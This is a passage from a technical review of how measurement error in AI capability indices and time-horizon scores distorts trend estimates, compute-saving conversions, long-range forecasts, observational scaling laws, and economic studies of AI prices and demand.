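The Policy Lab reports the two sets of dates separately. Pooling all ten sampling runs would give one wide interval whose middle might match neither solution. It would also weight the solutions six to four, based on where the runs happened to settle rather than how probable each solution is.

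Recomputing the frontier from random draws of each model's ability does not by itself remove selection bias. Suppose two models have the same true ability and independent score errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The higher of their two scores will be 1.0 points too high on average. If the draws are made using a flat prior, each draw adds new noise to the original error, and the higher of the two drawn abilities will be 1.4 points too high on average. A prior that described the population of models correctly would shrink the draws enough to prevent this.

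This effect may slightly skew Epoch AI's prediction band. At Claude Fable 5's release date, the band extends 5.0 points above the central line but 3.0 below it, while the interval for Fable 5's own score is almost symmetrical. Taking the highest of several noisy scores in each resample would push the band upwards, although lopsided errors in other models' scores probably contribute too.

*Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* models the selection that occurs when only the top few results are public. It finds that a series of these lists over time can identify a shared path for the frontier. In simulations with repeated lists, its method made the correct yes-or-no decision in 219 of 225 cases. A final list alone may not show when the progress happened, because different histories can produce the same list. This is a reason for an index like the ECI to archive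 old rankings and scores when its measurement model changes.

Trends in time horizons also need to account for measurement error. In the data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and many models are tested on the same ones. To carry this uncertainty into a trend, an analyst would resample the tasks, refit every model's time horizon to the same resampled set, pick the frontier again and refit the line. Drawing each horizon separately from its own interval would miss that an unusually easy set of tasks raises the horizons of all the models tested on it.

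### Acceleration in developers' risk assessments

AI developers have begun to use capability trends in safety decisions. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public code to build an internal index covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced this index in the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks from its models.

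Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. This can also affect slopes. If the older part of a trend relies mainly on public benchmarks and the newer part on internal ones, an error in linking the two sets appears as a jump at the changeover. If the trend is 14 points a year, a 3-point upward error would look like about two and a half months of extra progress. All the newer models would share this error, so the error bars on their individual scores would not reveal it.

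A developer may also use its internal benchmarks to guide training. Its models could then improve more on those benchmarks than in general ability, and a trend that switched from public to internal benchmarks would overstate acceleration. Comparing the slopes on internal and external benchmarks for the same models would help to separate real acceleration from gains specific to the internal benchmarks.

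Acceleration can be assessed for a single developer, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The meaning of a speed-up estimated this way depends on the baseline period. If that period begins after the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, a higher recent rate is a further speed-up. The recent period also tends to be short, and slopes are hardest to estimate over short periods.

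## What happens when score trends are turned into compute savings, time horizons and other predictions?

A gain of half a unit on a capability scale means little to most readers, so researchers convert score trends into more familiar quantities. Ho and colleagues converted them into a yearly saving in training compute and into the time horizon of future models. Both conversions combine the score trend with a second estimated slope and then take an exponential, so modest errors in the slopes become large errors in the result.

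### From scores to compute savings

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues measure the saving with the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when the training method stays the same, and b rises as methods improve. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. The average is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.
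2. Subtract k × ln(compute) from each model's capability to get its b, and fit a trend to b among frontier models. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Divide the second number by the first. A year of better methods is worth an increase of 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 in ln(compute), so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about six.

The trend leaves out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output, because their own training compute understates the total compute needed to make them.

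| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The paper's overall range of 1 to 50 times runs from the lowest limit in the last column to the highest. It is not a 95% interval, because the limits in each row are calculated as if that row's k were known.

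An error in k affects the result twice. A smaller k is a smaller divisor, and it also attributes less of the frontier's progress to compute, which makes b rise faster. Written out,

yearly saving = exp(capability trend / k − yearly growth in ln(compute))

The figures in the table are consistent with a capability trend of about 0.58 units a year among these models and compute growth of roughly fivefold a year. With those values, the compute saving is 5.9 times. It rises to 17 times if k is 0.04 lower, but falls only to 3.0 times if k is 0.04 higher.

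Ho and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to k, and a rough calculation supports them. The three values of k have a standard deviation of 0.042. If the right k for frontier models could differ from the average by that much, k would contribute a standard error of 0.85 to the exponent of 1.77. The trend in b contributes about 0.5, which brings the combined standard error to about 1.0 and gives a 95% range for the saving of roughly 0.8 to 40 times. Because this range is symmetric in the exponent but very lopsided in the saving, a forecaster who simulated many values of the exponent would find a median saving of 5.9 times but a mean of about 9.5.

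If errors in k average out across the three families, k's contribution falls to 0.49, about the same as b's. Which figure applies depends on whether the families' true slopes differ or the scores are just noisy. Each family has only four models. If four models are evenly spaced over a tenfold range of compute, independent score errors of 0.07 units would give k a standard error of 0.04, enough to explain all the spread. Judging by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, 0.07 units is about 1.6 ECI points, and many small models have larger errors.

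Other ways of estimating the saving give quite different answers:

| Method | Yearly compute saving |
|---|---|
| k from the three Llama families | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| The same k, but with frontier models chosen by b | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) |
| One regression of capability on ln(compute) and release date | 20 times (7 to 40) |
| Comparing models of similar capability | Median 10 times, range 2 to 400 |

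Choosing frontier models by b favours models whose compute was underestimated as well as those with lucky scores, though this bias would not affect the trend if it were constant over time. Ho and colleagues point out that estimating k from all models at once is also biased. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate of k includes some of the effect of algorithmic progress, which makes the estimated compute saving too low.

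The regression on compute and date can be biased in the opposite direction, because compute is a predictor and is often only estimated. Error in compute would shrink k and shift part of compute's effect to the date coefficient, and both changes raise the estimated saving. Score noise does not bias this regression, because capability is the outcome.

The last method sorts models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and searches each band for later models that used less compute. With a k of 0.168, a model at the top of a band needs six times as much compute as one at the bottom, a difference as large as the yearly saving the method is meant to detect. Some bands also contain only a few models, so an estimated saving of 400 times a year is not surprising.

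### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

An error that stretches the whole scale evenly does not change the compute saving or the ratio between two trends on the same scale. If the scores exaggerated every difference in ability by 10%, the rise in b would be 0.327 instead of 0.297 and k would be 0.185 instead of 0.168. Their ratio would still be 1.77, provided that both slopes come from the same set of scores.

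Uneven stretching does affect the estimated compute saving, because the Llama models used to estimate k are mostly less capable than the frontier models used for the trend. If overestimated benchmark difficulties exaggerated gains at the frontier by 10% but left the Llama scores correct, the true capability trend would be 0.525 units a year instead of 0.578, and the saving would be 4.3 times instead of 5.9.

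METR's time horizons are also more sensitive than their doubling time to errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those estimates through to the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

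Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line relating capability to log horizon could be too steep for long tasks if many of the models used to fit it had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

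### From scores to time horizons

Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's time horizons for about 26 models. They fitted a straight line to a random 60% of the models and kept the other 40% for validation. The scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The fitted line, given earlier for the logarithm of the horizon, becomes

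time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

At the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would grow 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues extend the trend by three years, to October 2028, and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are weeks of 168 hours, so 17 weeks is about 71 working weeks of 40 hours.

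Adding three years of growth to GPT-5's score of 2.65 reproduces both limits of that interval. Growth at the trend's lower limit of 0.45 per year gives a score of 4.00, which the equation converts to 2.6 weeks, and growth at the upper limit of 0.67 gives 4.66, or 30 weeks. The interval therefore includes only uncertainty in the trend. The same calculation does not reproduce the central figure of 17 weeks, which would need a score of about 4.5. Growth at the trend's central estimate of 0.55 gives a score of 4.30, or 7.9 weeks.

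The next table gives the rough size of the error at each step. It assumes that the about 16 models used for the fit had an average score of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.35 and an R² that was also 0.85.

| Source of error | Standard deviation in log horizon | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the frontier trend, over three years | 0.62 | Yes |
| Slope of the fitted equation, with an 11% standard error | 0.95 | No |
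| Scatter of individual models around the equation | 0.54 | No |
| GPT-5's starting score, if its error is 0.05 units | 0.18 | No |

The slope of the equation matters most because the forecast lies 2.3 units above the average score in the fit, far outside the range of the data. If the errors are independent, the four errors together give a 95% range of about 0.7 to 96 weeks around the central 7.9. The true range could be somewhat narrower, since an error in the capability scale would push the two slopes in opposite directions. It could also be wider, because the table leaves out systematic errors in METR's task times and any change in the trend. If all the horizons were off by a factor of 2.3, that alone would move the central forecast to 3.4 or 18 weeks.

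The horizons have also changed since Ho and colleagues fitted their equation. METR (2026) re-estimated them after expanding its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even with the larger suite, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A high R² also does not guarantee a good prediction for a single model. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI used the ECI to predict time horizons in December 2025, with an R² of 0.92. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.6 hours, while METR estimated 4.8 hours, with an interval that included the prediction. Errors in the ECI alone can cause noticeable misses. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval is 6.4 points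 wide, so the horizons predicted from its two ends would differ by a factor of 2.4.

The three-year forecast is consistent with new results from its first year so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 results as evidence of rapid gains that are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models reached a time horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-5's score in October 2025, the trend and the equation imply 28 hours for November 2026, with a range of 19 to 46 hours based on the trend's limits. The reported 40 hours is within that range but above the central value. This comparison covers only the first 13 months, so errors in the slopes have had little time to accumulate.

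### Predicting an outcome and explaining it

Attenuation is a problem for an analyst who wants to know how much an outcome would change if ability itself changed, but the attenuated slope is often the right one for predicting the outcome from a new noisy score.

In the running example, where the noise variance is 0.25, the fitted slope is 0.8β. A new model that scores 2.0 has an expected ability of 1.6, so the best prediction is 1.6β, which the attenuated slope gives. The corrected slope gives 2.0β, because multiplying it by the raw score counts the lucky part of the score as ability. When β is 1, using the corrected slope raises the average squared error due to score noise from 0.20 to 0.25.

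This advantage depends on the new scores being as noisy as the old ones. The table shows the effect of keeping the slope from the original data when the new models' scores have a different amount of noise. The last three columns give the average squared error from imperfect knowledge of ability, again with β equal to 1.

| Noise variance of new scores | Best slope | Error with attenuated slope (0.8) | Error with corrected slope (1.0) | Error with best slope |
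|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The corrected slope predicts better than the attenuated one only if the noise variance of the new scores is below about 0.11. For very noisy scores, even the attenuated slope is too steep. An analyst who knows the standard error of each new model's score can instead shrink the score by the appropriate amount and then apply the corrected slope.

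Predictions from Anthropic's internal capability index show how the precision of scores can change between releases. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted the logarithm of METR's time horizons to the index, with an R² above 0.99, and predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For its next release, Anthropic calculated the scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* refitted the line to the new scores, and the predictions for Mythos Preview fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours.

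Refitting was the right response. If noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, a score with a reliability of 0.80 on 25 evaluations would have a reliability of 0.64 on 11, and the old slope would be too steep for the less reliable score. With an R² above 0.99, there was probably little noise to begin with, so the different mix of evaluations may explain more of the change than the loss of precision.

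METR's measurements did not show whether the predictions were accurate. METR found an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, well below both figures, but it tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic scored. The model's 50% horizon was above 16 hours, beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

The attenuated slope is also the wrong one to use when the new models come from a more capable population. Suppose average ability has risen from 0 to 3.0 and a new model scores 4.0. Its expected ability is 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.8, so the prediction should be 3.8β. The attenuated slope predicts 3.2β because it shrinks the score towards the old average of 0. The corrected slope predicts 4.0β, which is closer.

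A long-range forecast from a trend needs the corrected slope. The score of 4.30 that the frontier trend gives for October 2028 is an average expected level, not one model's noisy result, so there is no individual luck to discount. If the scores behind the time-horizon equation had a reliability of 0.95, correction would raise the slope from 3.69 to 3.88. Because the forecast score is 2.3 units above the average score in the fit, the steeper slope would lengthen the predicted horizon by 56%, from 7.9 weeks to about 12. An analyst could reasonably use the uncorrected slope to predict the time horizon of next month's model from its score, and the corrected slope to forecast 2028.

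### Observational scaling laws

Researchers were predicting one result from a summary of others before these indices existed. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to forecast, without training new models, how complex abilities would improve with scale. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 publicly available models from 21 families and reduced them to a few principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%.

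The method then relates training compute to task performance in two steps. Within each family, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9 for the first component. A single S-shaped curve, shared by all families, then relates the components to performance on some other task. Families may still differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, whereas Ho and colleagues average k across families to get a single compute slope.

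Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones. In the main test, they used 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B to predict the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale, predictions based on the components were much more accurate than those based on training compute. In a separate test on agent tasks, which require a series of actions, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from models well below its level. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They report that these predictions were accurate too.

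They left a school mathematics benchmark out of the components when predicting arithmetic tasks, because the overlap would have made the test too easy. Leaving it out also reduces the noise shared by the predictor and the outcome.

The method calculates the components directly from observed results, so it has no error term for ability. Omitting one is defensible for prediction, because less than 1% of the benchmark results were missing. The models' components therefore probably had similar precision, and the fitted slopes would already allow for the noise. The omission is less defensible when Ruan and colleagues interpret the weights as showing which skills matter for agents, or convert capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. That conversion divides by an estimated compute slope and takes an exponential, so it magnifies errors in the same way as the compute-saving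 calculation.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) criticises observational scaling laws for ignoring measurement error and proposes a latent-factor model that includes error and model size. Kearns fitted each method to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving out one of 19 tasks at a time and predicting it. The average squared error on test data was 1.156 for the latent-factor model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The first two are not significantly different (p = 0.64), and one task, working out when events happened, accounts for about 70% of the gap between them. This test does not show that modelling the error improves prediction, though it may make the abilities easier to interpret.

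Missing data are a bigger problem. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested observational scaling laws on 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the results available. The median error was 5.9 percentage points when they built the components from the eight most widely used benchmarks, and 12.2 when they first filled in the missing results with estimates. Their own method, which uses every available result for a model, had a median error of 4.6 points. They still consider observational scaling laws better for predicting how a model stronger than any in the data will perform.

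Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested how prediction error changes with the number of known results for a new model. For each of 27 models, they fitted the method using only older models, revealed a few of the new model's results and predicted the rest. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known result, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats capabilities as latent variables, allows for differences between model families, and adds statistical guarantees. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses observational scaling laws to study whether better models will be more useful for simulating people in social science.

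*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways of forecasting benchmark results. The best one used release date to predict the first principal component, then used that component to predict the benchmark. A similar method that replaced the component with Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, was a close second. Both methods fit a curve to individual models' noisy scores and then apply it to a value from a trend line. Attenuation would therefore make their long-range forecasts change too slowly, as it does for time horizons.

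## How much did the treatment of error matter in studies of AI markets?

Economists have begun to use capability scores to study what AI costs and which models buyers choose. Both kinds of study use capability as a predictor, so noise in the scores can weaken its estimated effect. Zhu estimated the same price index with three treatments of that noise, and the estimated annual fall in log prices ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which studies demand, found that noise could have reduced its main coefficient by at most 7%.

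### Why a price index needs capability scores

Developers usually charge for AI models by the token, a short piece of text. A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each existing model, fell by only 7% a year on Zhu's data between January 2025 and July 2026. Most improvement comes from new models, which tend to launch at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpass. Buyers then get more capability for about the same money, but the index does not record this gain.

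A hedonic index instead estimates how the price changes when quality stays constant. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. For the 500 models with both prices and scores, the regression is

log price = α + β × capability + month effect + residual

The price gradient, β, is the increase in log price associated with one more unit of capability. The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. Because β changes over the period, Zhu fits the regression in overlapping 13-month windows and chains together the last monthly change from each.

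Least squares makes the residuals average zero within every month, so each movement of the index splits exactly into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, so the whole measured decline comes from the adjustment for capability. That adjustment is the gradient β multiplied by the rise in average capability, which was about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, or 1.0 a year. The log price index would fall by about 0.93 a year if β were 1.0 and by about 0.43 if β were 0.5, but it would rise by 0.07 if β were zero.

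Noise in the scores affects the index mainly through the gradient. It has little effect on average capability, because independent errors mostly cancel across hundreds of models.

### Three treatments of the same scores

The table gives Zhu's results with all ten anchor benchmarks in the scale. The gradient is per standard deviation of capability, and the last column converts each rate into the July 2026 price of capability that cost $100 in January 2025.

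| Treatment | Median price gradient | Annual fall in log price (95% interval) | Annual fall | Price in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 40% | $47 |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 53% | $32 |
| Plug-in estimation | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 59% | $26 |

The estimated rise in average capability was between 1.45 and 1.48 standard deviations under all three treatments of error, so almost all of the difference between the rates comes from the gradient.

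Before the analysis, Zhu had committed to using plausible values, with 20 draws per model. The draws were conditioned on benchmark scores but not on prices, as they need to be when used as a predictor. Across the 18 windows, the median ratio of the gradient from the draws to the plug-in gradient was 0.61.

Zhu fits the scale by maximum likelihood, so each draw is roughly the plug-in score, which is already noisy, plus more noise. The extra noise flattens the slope, as it does with draws from the published ECI intervals.

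A ratio of 0.61 implies that the added noise had about 0.64 times the variance of the plug-in scores. A few badly measured models could cause most of the attenuation. The median standard error of 0.135 seems too small to produce that much noise, but the largest is 3.337, and one model with that error contributes as much error variance as about 600 models with the median error.

Zhu describes the rate of 0.51 as the most conservative of the three. It is conservative only in the sense that its bias makes the decline look slower, so it should not count as an unbiased estimate with an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

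The order of the other two rates is harder to explain. Classical error makes the plug-in gradient too flat, so calibration should make it steeper. In Zhu's data, calibration made it flatter, from 1.00 to 0.82.

The unexpected order may arise because a single gradient does not describe this market. Zhu's main calibration shrinks each score towards the average for models that entered in the same month, which reduces the differences among models of the same age but keeps those between older and newer ones. New models are often much more capable than old ones at a similar price, so calibration gives more weight to comparisons in which price hardly rises with capability. Errors related to price could also produce this order. Either explanation would violate the calibration's assumptions, so the calibrated rate should not be preferred just because it falls between the other two. Zhu does not claim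 to know which treatment is right.

The three intervals also cover different errors. The interval for plausible values includes both variation between draws of capability and the sampling of prices, while the other two include only price sampling. The calibration interval of 0.43 to 1.07 would probably be wider if it allowed for uncertainty in the group averages and the shrinkage weights.

Other choices moved the result by similar amounts. With plausible values, starting the index in February 2025 instead of January reduced the annual fall from 0.51 to 0.43. Extending it to August 2026 increased the fall to 0.73, close to the main result in the paper's first version. Zhu dropped August from the main result because the August prices came from a different source. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall under plausible values, and the index did not fall from January to July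 2026.

The treatment of error mattered much less for the price of a completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In the series that starts in April 2025, the estimated annual change in log price was +0.31 with plausible values and +0.27 with plug-in scores, and both intervals run from about −0.6 to +1.4. Better treatment of capability error would not show whether this price was rising or falling, because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026.

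### Six benchmarks and the distances between models

Zhu uses the ten anchor benchmarks to put older and newer models on one scale. An anchor can distort that scale if models from some years do better on it than their general ability predicts. Zhu tested for this by comparing models released in different calendar years, and flagged six of the nine anchors with enough data: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC (a set of school science questions). Contamination, meaning that test questions leaked into training data, could explain this pattern. The test cannot prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

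Refitting the scale without the six flagged anchors made the estimated price decline much slower, but it hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998 across 496 priced models.

| Treatment | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
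| Plug-in estimation | 0.89 | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

For calibration and plug-in estimation, the intervals for the differences exclude zero even though the intervals for the separate rates overlap. Zhu calculated both rates from the same resampled prices, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the sampling error.

Changing the anchors lowered the plug-in rate by 0.51, while switching from plug-in scores to plausible values lowered the rate by 0.38. Without the flagged anchors, the three treatments differed by only 0.04. An analyst who tried only that version of the scale might have concluded that the treatment of error didn't matter.

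A regression can change this much while the ranks stay the same because its slope depends on the distances between models. Suppose that models A and B are on sale in the first month, and C and D replace them in the second. Two capability scales put the four models in the same order:

| Model | Month | Log price | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
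| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order, and average capability rises by 3 on each. Average log price is 0.5 in both months. On the first scale, log price rises by 1 per unit of capability within each month, so the log price of constant capability falls by 3 between the months. On the second scale, the models within each month are twice as far apart, so log price rises by only 0.5 per unit and the fall is 1.5.

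Much the same happened in Zhu's data. Removing the six flagged anchors cut the median plug-in gradient from 1.00 to 0.48, while the rise in average capability barely changed (1.48 standard deviations before, 1.55 after). Removing them also reversed the gradient's apparent trend over the period, from a fall with all ten anchors (1.24 to 0.63) to a rise with the remaining four (0.27 to 0.49).

A high rank correlation between two capability indices is therefore weak evidence that a regression would give similar results with either one. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, lower than the 0.998 between the two versions of Zhu's scale. Replacing Zhu's scale with the ECI could change the estimated price decline by even more than removing the anchors did.

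The slower rates are not necessarily more accurate, because both versions of the scale include benchmarks with signs of a problem. Another of Zhu's tests checks for contamination more directly by comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication. Only three anchors had enough models in both groups: WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons. All three showed a difference, and all are among the four anchors that remain after the exclusion.

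### Why frontier scores look more precise

The median standard error of the scores fell from 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 for the most capable fifth. Zhu had expected scores to be least precise for the strongest models, because they score close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

The main reason is that developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. When Zhu took the number of results per model into account, the share of variation in standard errors that was explained rose from 13% to 69%. The models that need the most correction in the price regression are therefore mostly older or weaker ones with few results. Leaving them out would reduce the attenuation, but the index would describe only the better-tested part of the market.

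The measurement model may overstate how precise the frontier scores are. It converts each result to log-odds and assumes the same noise everywhere on that scale, with a standard deviation of 0.449. The assumed scatter is therefore about 11 percentage points around an expected result of 50% but only 0.4 points around 99%. A nearly perfect result then provides as much evidence about ability as one near 50%, so saturation cannot widen a model's standard error.

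Zhu tried two more flexible measurement models, one with beta-distributed results and one with a separate noise level for each benchmark. Neither gave stable estimates on these data. Answers to individual questions were available for five benchmarks, and each was most informative about models below its own top tenth. Extra testing probably makes frontier scores more precise, but by less than the standard errors imply.

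### Demand for competing models

Error in capability scores was a much smaller problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which studies how quickly a trained model loses value as competitors release better ones. The paper uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A typical frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period.

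To explain that decline, the paper estimates how strongly buyers respond to capability and price:

log(model's share / share of outside options) = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × log price + other terms

The outside options are free services and models that the researchers could not match to benchmark data. The other terms include a model's speed and separate effects for each developer and week. The capability coefficient has a standard error of 0.37. One extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a model's share, relative to the outside options, by about 15.

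The capability scores come from a one-factor model fitted to benchmark results published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The data cover 733 AI models and 40 items, counting each version of a benchmark as a separate item. The researchers put a standard normal prior on abilities, draw from the posterior by Gibbs sampling, and use each AI model's posterior mean as its capability score.

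These scores are shrunken towards the population mean, but only by about 1% of the distance for a typical posterior standard deviation of 0.12. Unshrunken scores would therefore have given almost the same regression.

The paper estimates a reliability of 0.93 among models from the same developer, which gives the bound of 7%. Correcting for the full 7% would raise the capability coefficient from 2.74 to about 2.95, just over half a standard error, and the multiplier from 15 to about 19. The paper predicts a model's yearly loss of share by multiplying the coefficient by the growth of its competitors' capability. That prediction would rise from 2.78 to about 2.99 log points, so a model would lose 95% of its share in a year instead of 94%.

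The contrast with the price index is mainly due to how evenly the models were tested. Artificial Analysis runs a common set of tests, and the models in its data have results on a median of 17 items. Zhu combines public results from many sources, with an average of about five benchmarks per model. The prior in the demand study also limits the uncertainty caused by sparse results. Even for a model with few results, the posterior standard deviation cannot greatly exceed that of the prior, so no model's uncertainty comes close to Zhu's largest standard error of 3.337.

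The bound is only as good as the posterior standard deviations behind it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* includes several checks that use other measures of capability:

| Capability measure | Coefficient | Baseline on the same sample |
|---|---|---|
| Main scale, with Artificial Analysis's overall index as an instrument | 2.78 | 2.74 |
| Knowledge tests only | 2.48 | 2.75 |
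| Tests of agentic tasks only | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| Main scale, with the agentic score as an instrument | 3.07 | 2.86 |
| ECI | 2.05 | 1.85 |

The first check is weaker than it looks, because both measures come from Artificial Analysis's benchmark results and probably share much of their noise. The paper attributes the lower coefficients in the next two rows to extra noise in scores based on fewer tests. Narrower tests may also measure a different ability, so attenuation may not explain all of the 30% drop for agentic tasks.

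For the fourth row, the paper describes the errors in the agentic score as independent of those in the main scale, but they cannot be entirely independent because the main scale includes the same agentic tests. If this shared noise were the only problem, the instrument would remove only part of the attenuation, and the true coefficient would be above 3.07.

The ECI is a more independent check because Epoch AI uses a different set of benchmarks. Only 93 of the models in the regression had scores on both scales. Among these, the coefficient was 11% higher with the ECI, but the predicted yearly loss of share differed by only 3%, at 2.34 log points with the ECI and 2.27 with the paper's own scores. Both are well below the full-sample prediction of 2.78, so the choice of models affected the result more than the choice of capability scale.

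The paper also compares predicted and observed losses of share across twelve uses, such as programming and translation. If capability coefficients were 7% too low and everything else were right, observed losses would be about 1.08 times as large as predicted. The estimated ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.10. The test shows no sign of severe attenuation, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 7% attenuation from none.

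### Thresholds, price tiers and weights

Many price studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, so score error affects which models qualify. Zhu tested this with two thresholds set at January 2025 levels. Among models above the median capability, the log of the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year in every set of plausible values. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84 a year, but the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1.45 across the sets. Typically only seven models passed the higher threshold in January 2025, so the starting price could depend on whether a single cheap model scored just above or just below it.

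*The Price of Progress* (2025) regresses the price of running a benchmark on time, with benchmark performance as a control. It calculates that price from the number of tokens a model used and the lowest available token prices. According to Zhu's summary, prices fell five- to tenfold a year, or 1.6 to 2.3 in natural logs. This is much faster than the decline in Zhu's index, but it applies to the price of running a benchmark with the cheapest providers.

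Noise in the performance results would probably make the estimated price decline too slow. Better performance raises prices, and the date coefficient would pick up some of that effect, which would offset part of the decline. Correcting for the noise would then widen the gap between the two studies.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compare the prices of models with similar scores on Artificial Analysis's overall index. They find open-source models about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. They caution that a gain from 20 to 21 on the index may not be the same improvement as a gain from 60 to 61. They also think the choice of benchmark is unlikely to matter much, because results on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Zhu's anchor test gives reason to doubt this for regressions that depend on the distances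 between scores, though comparisons of models with nearly equal scores are less affected.

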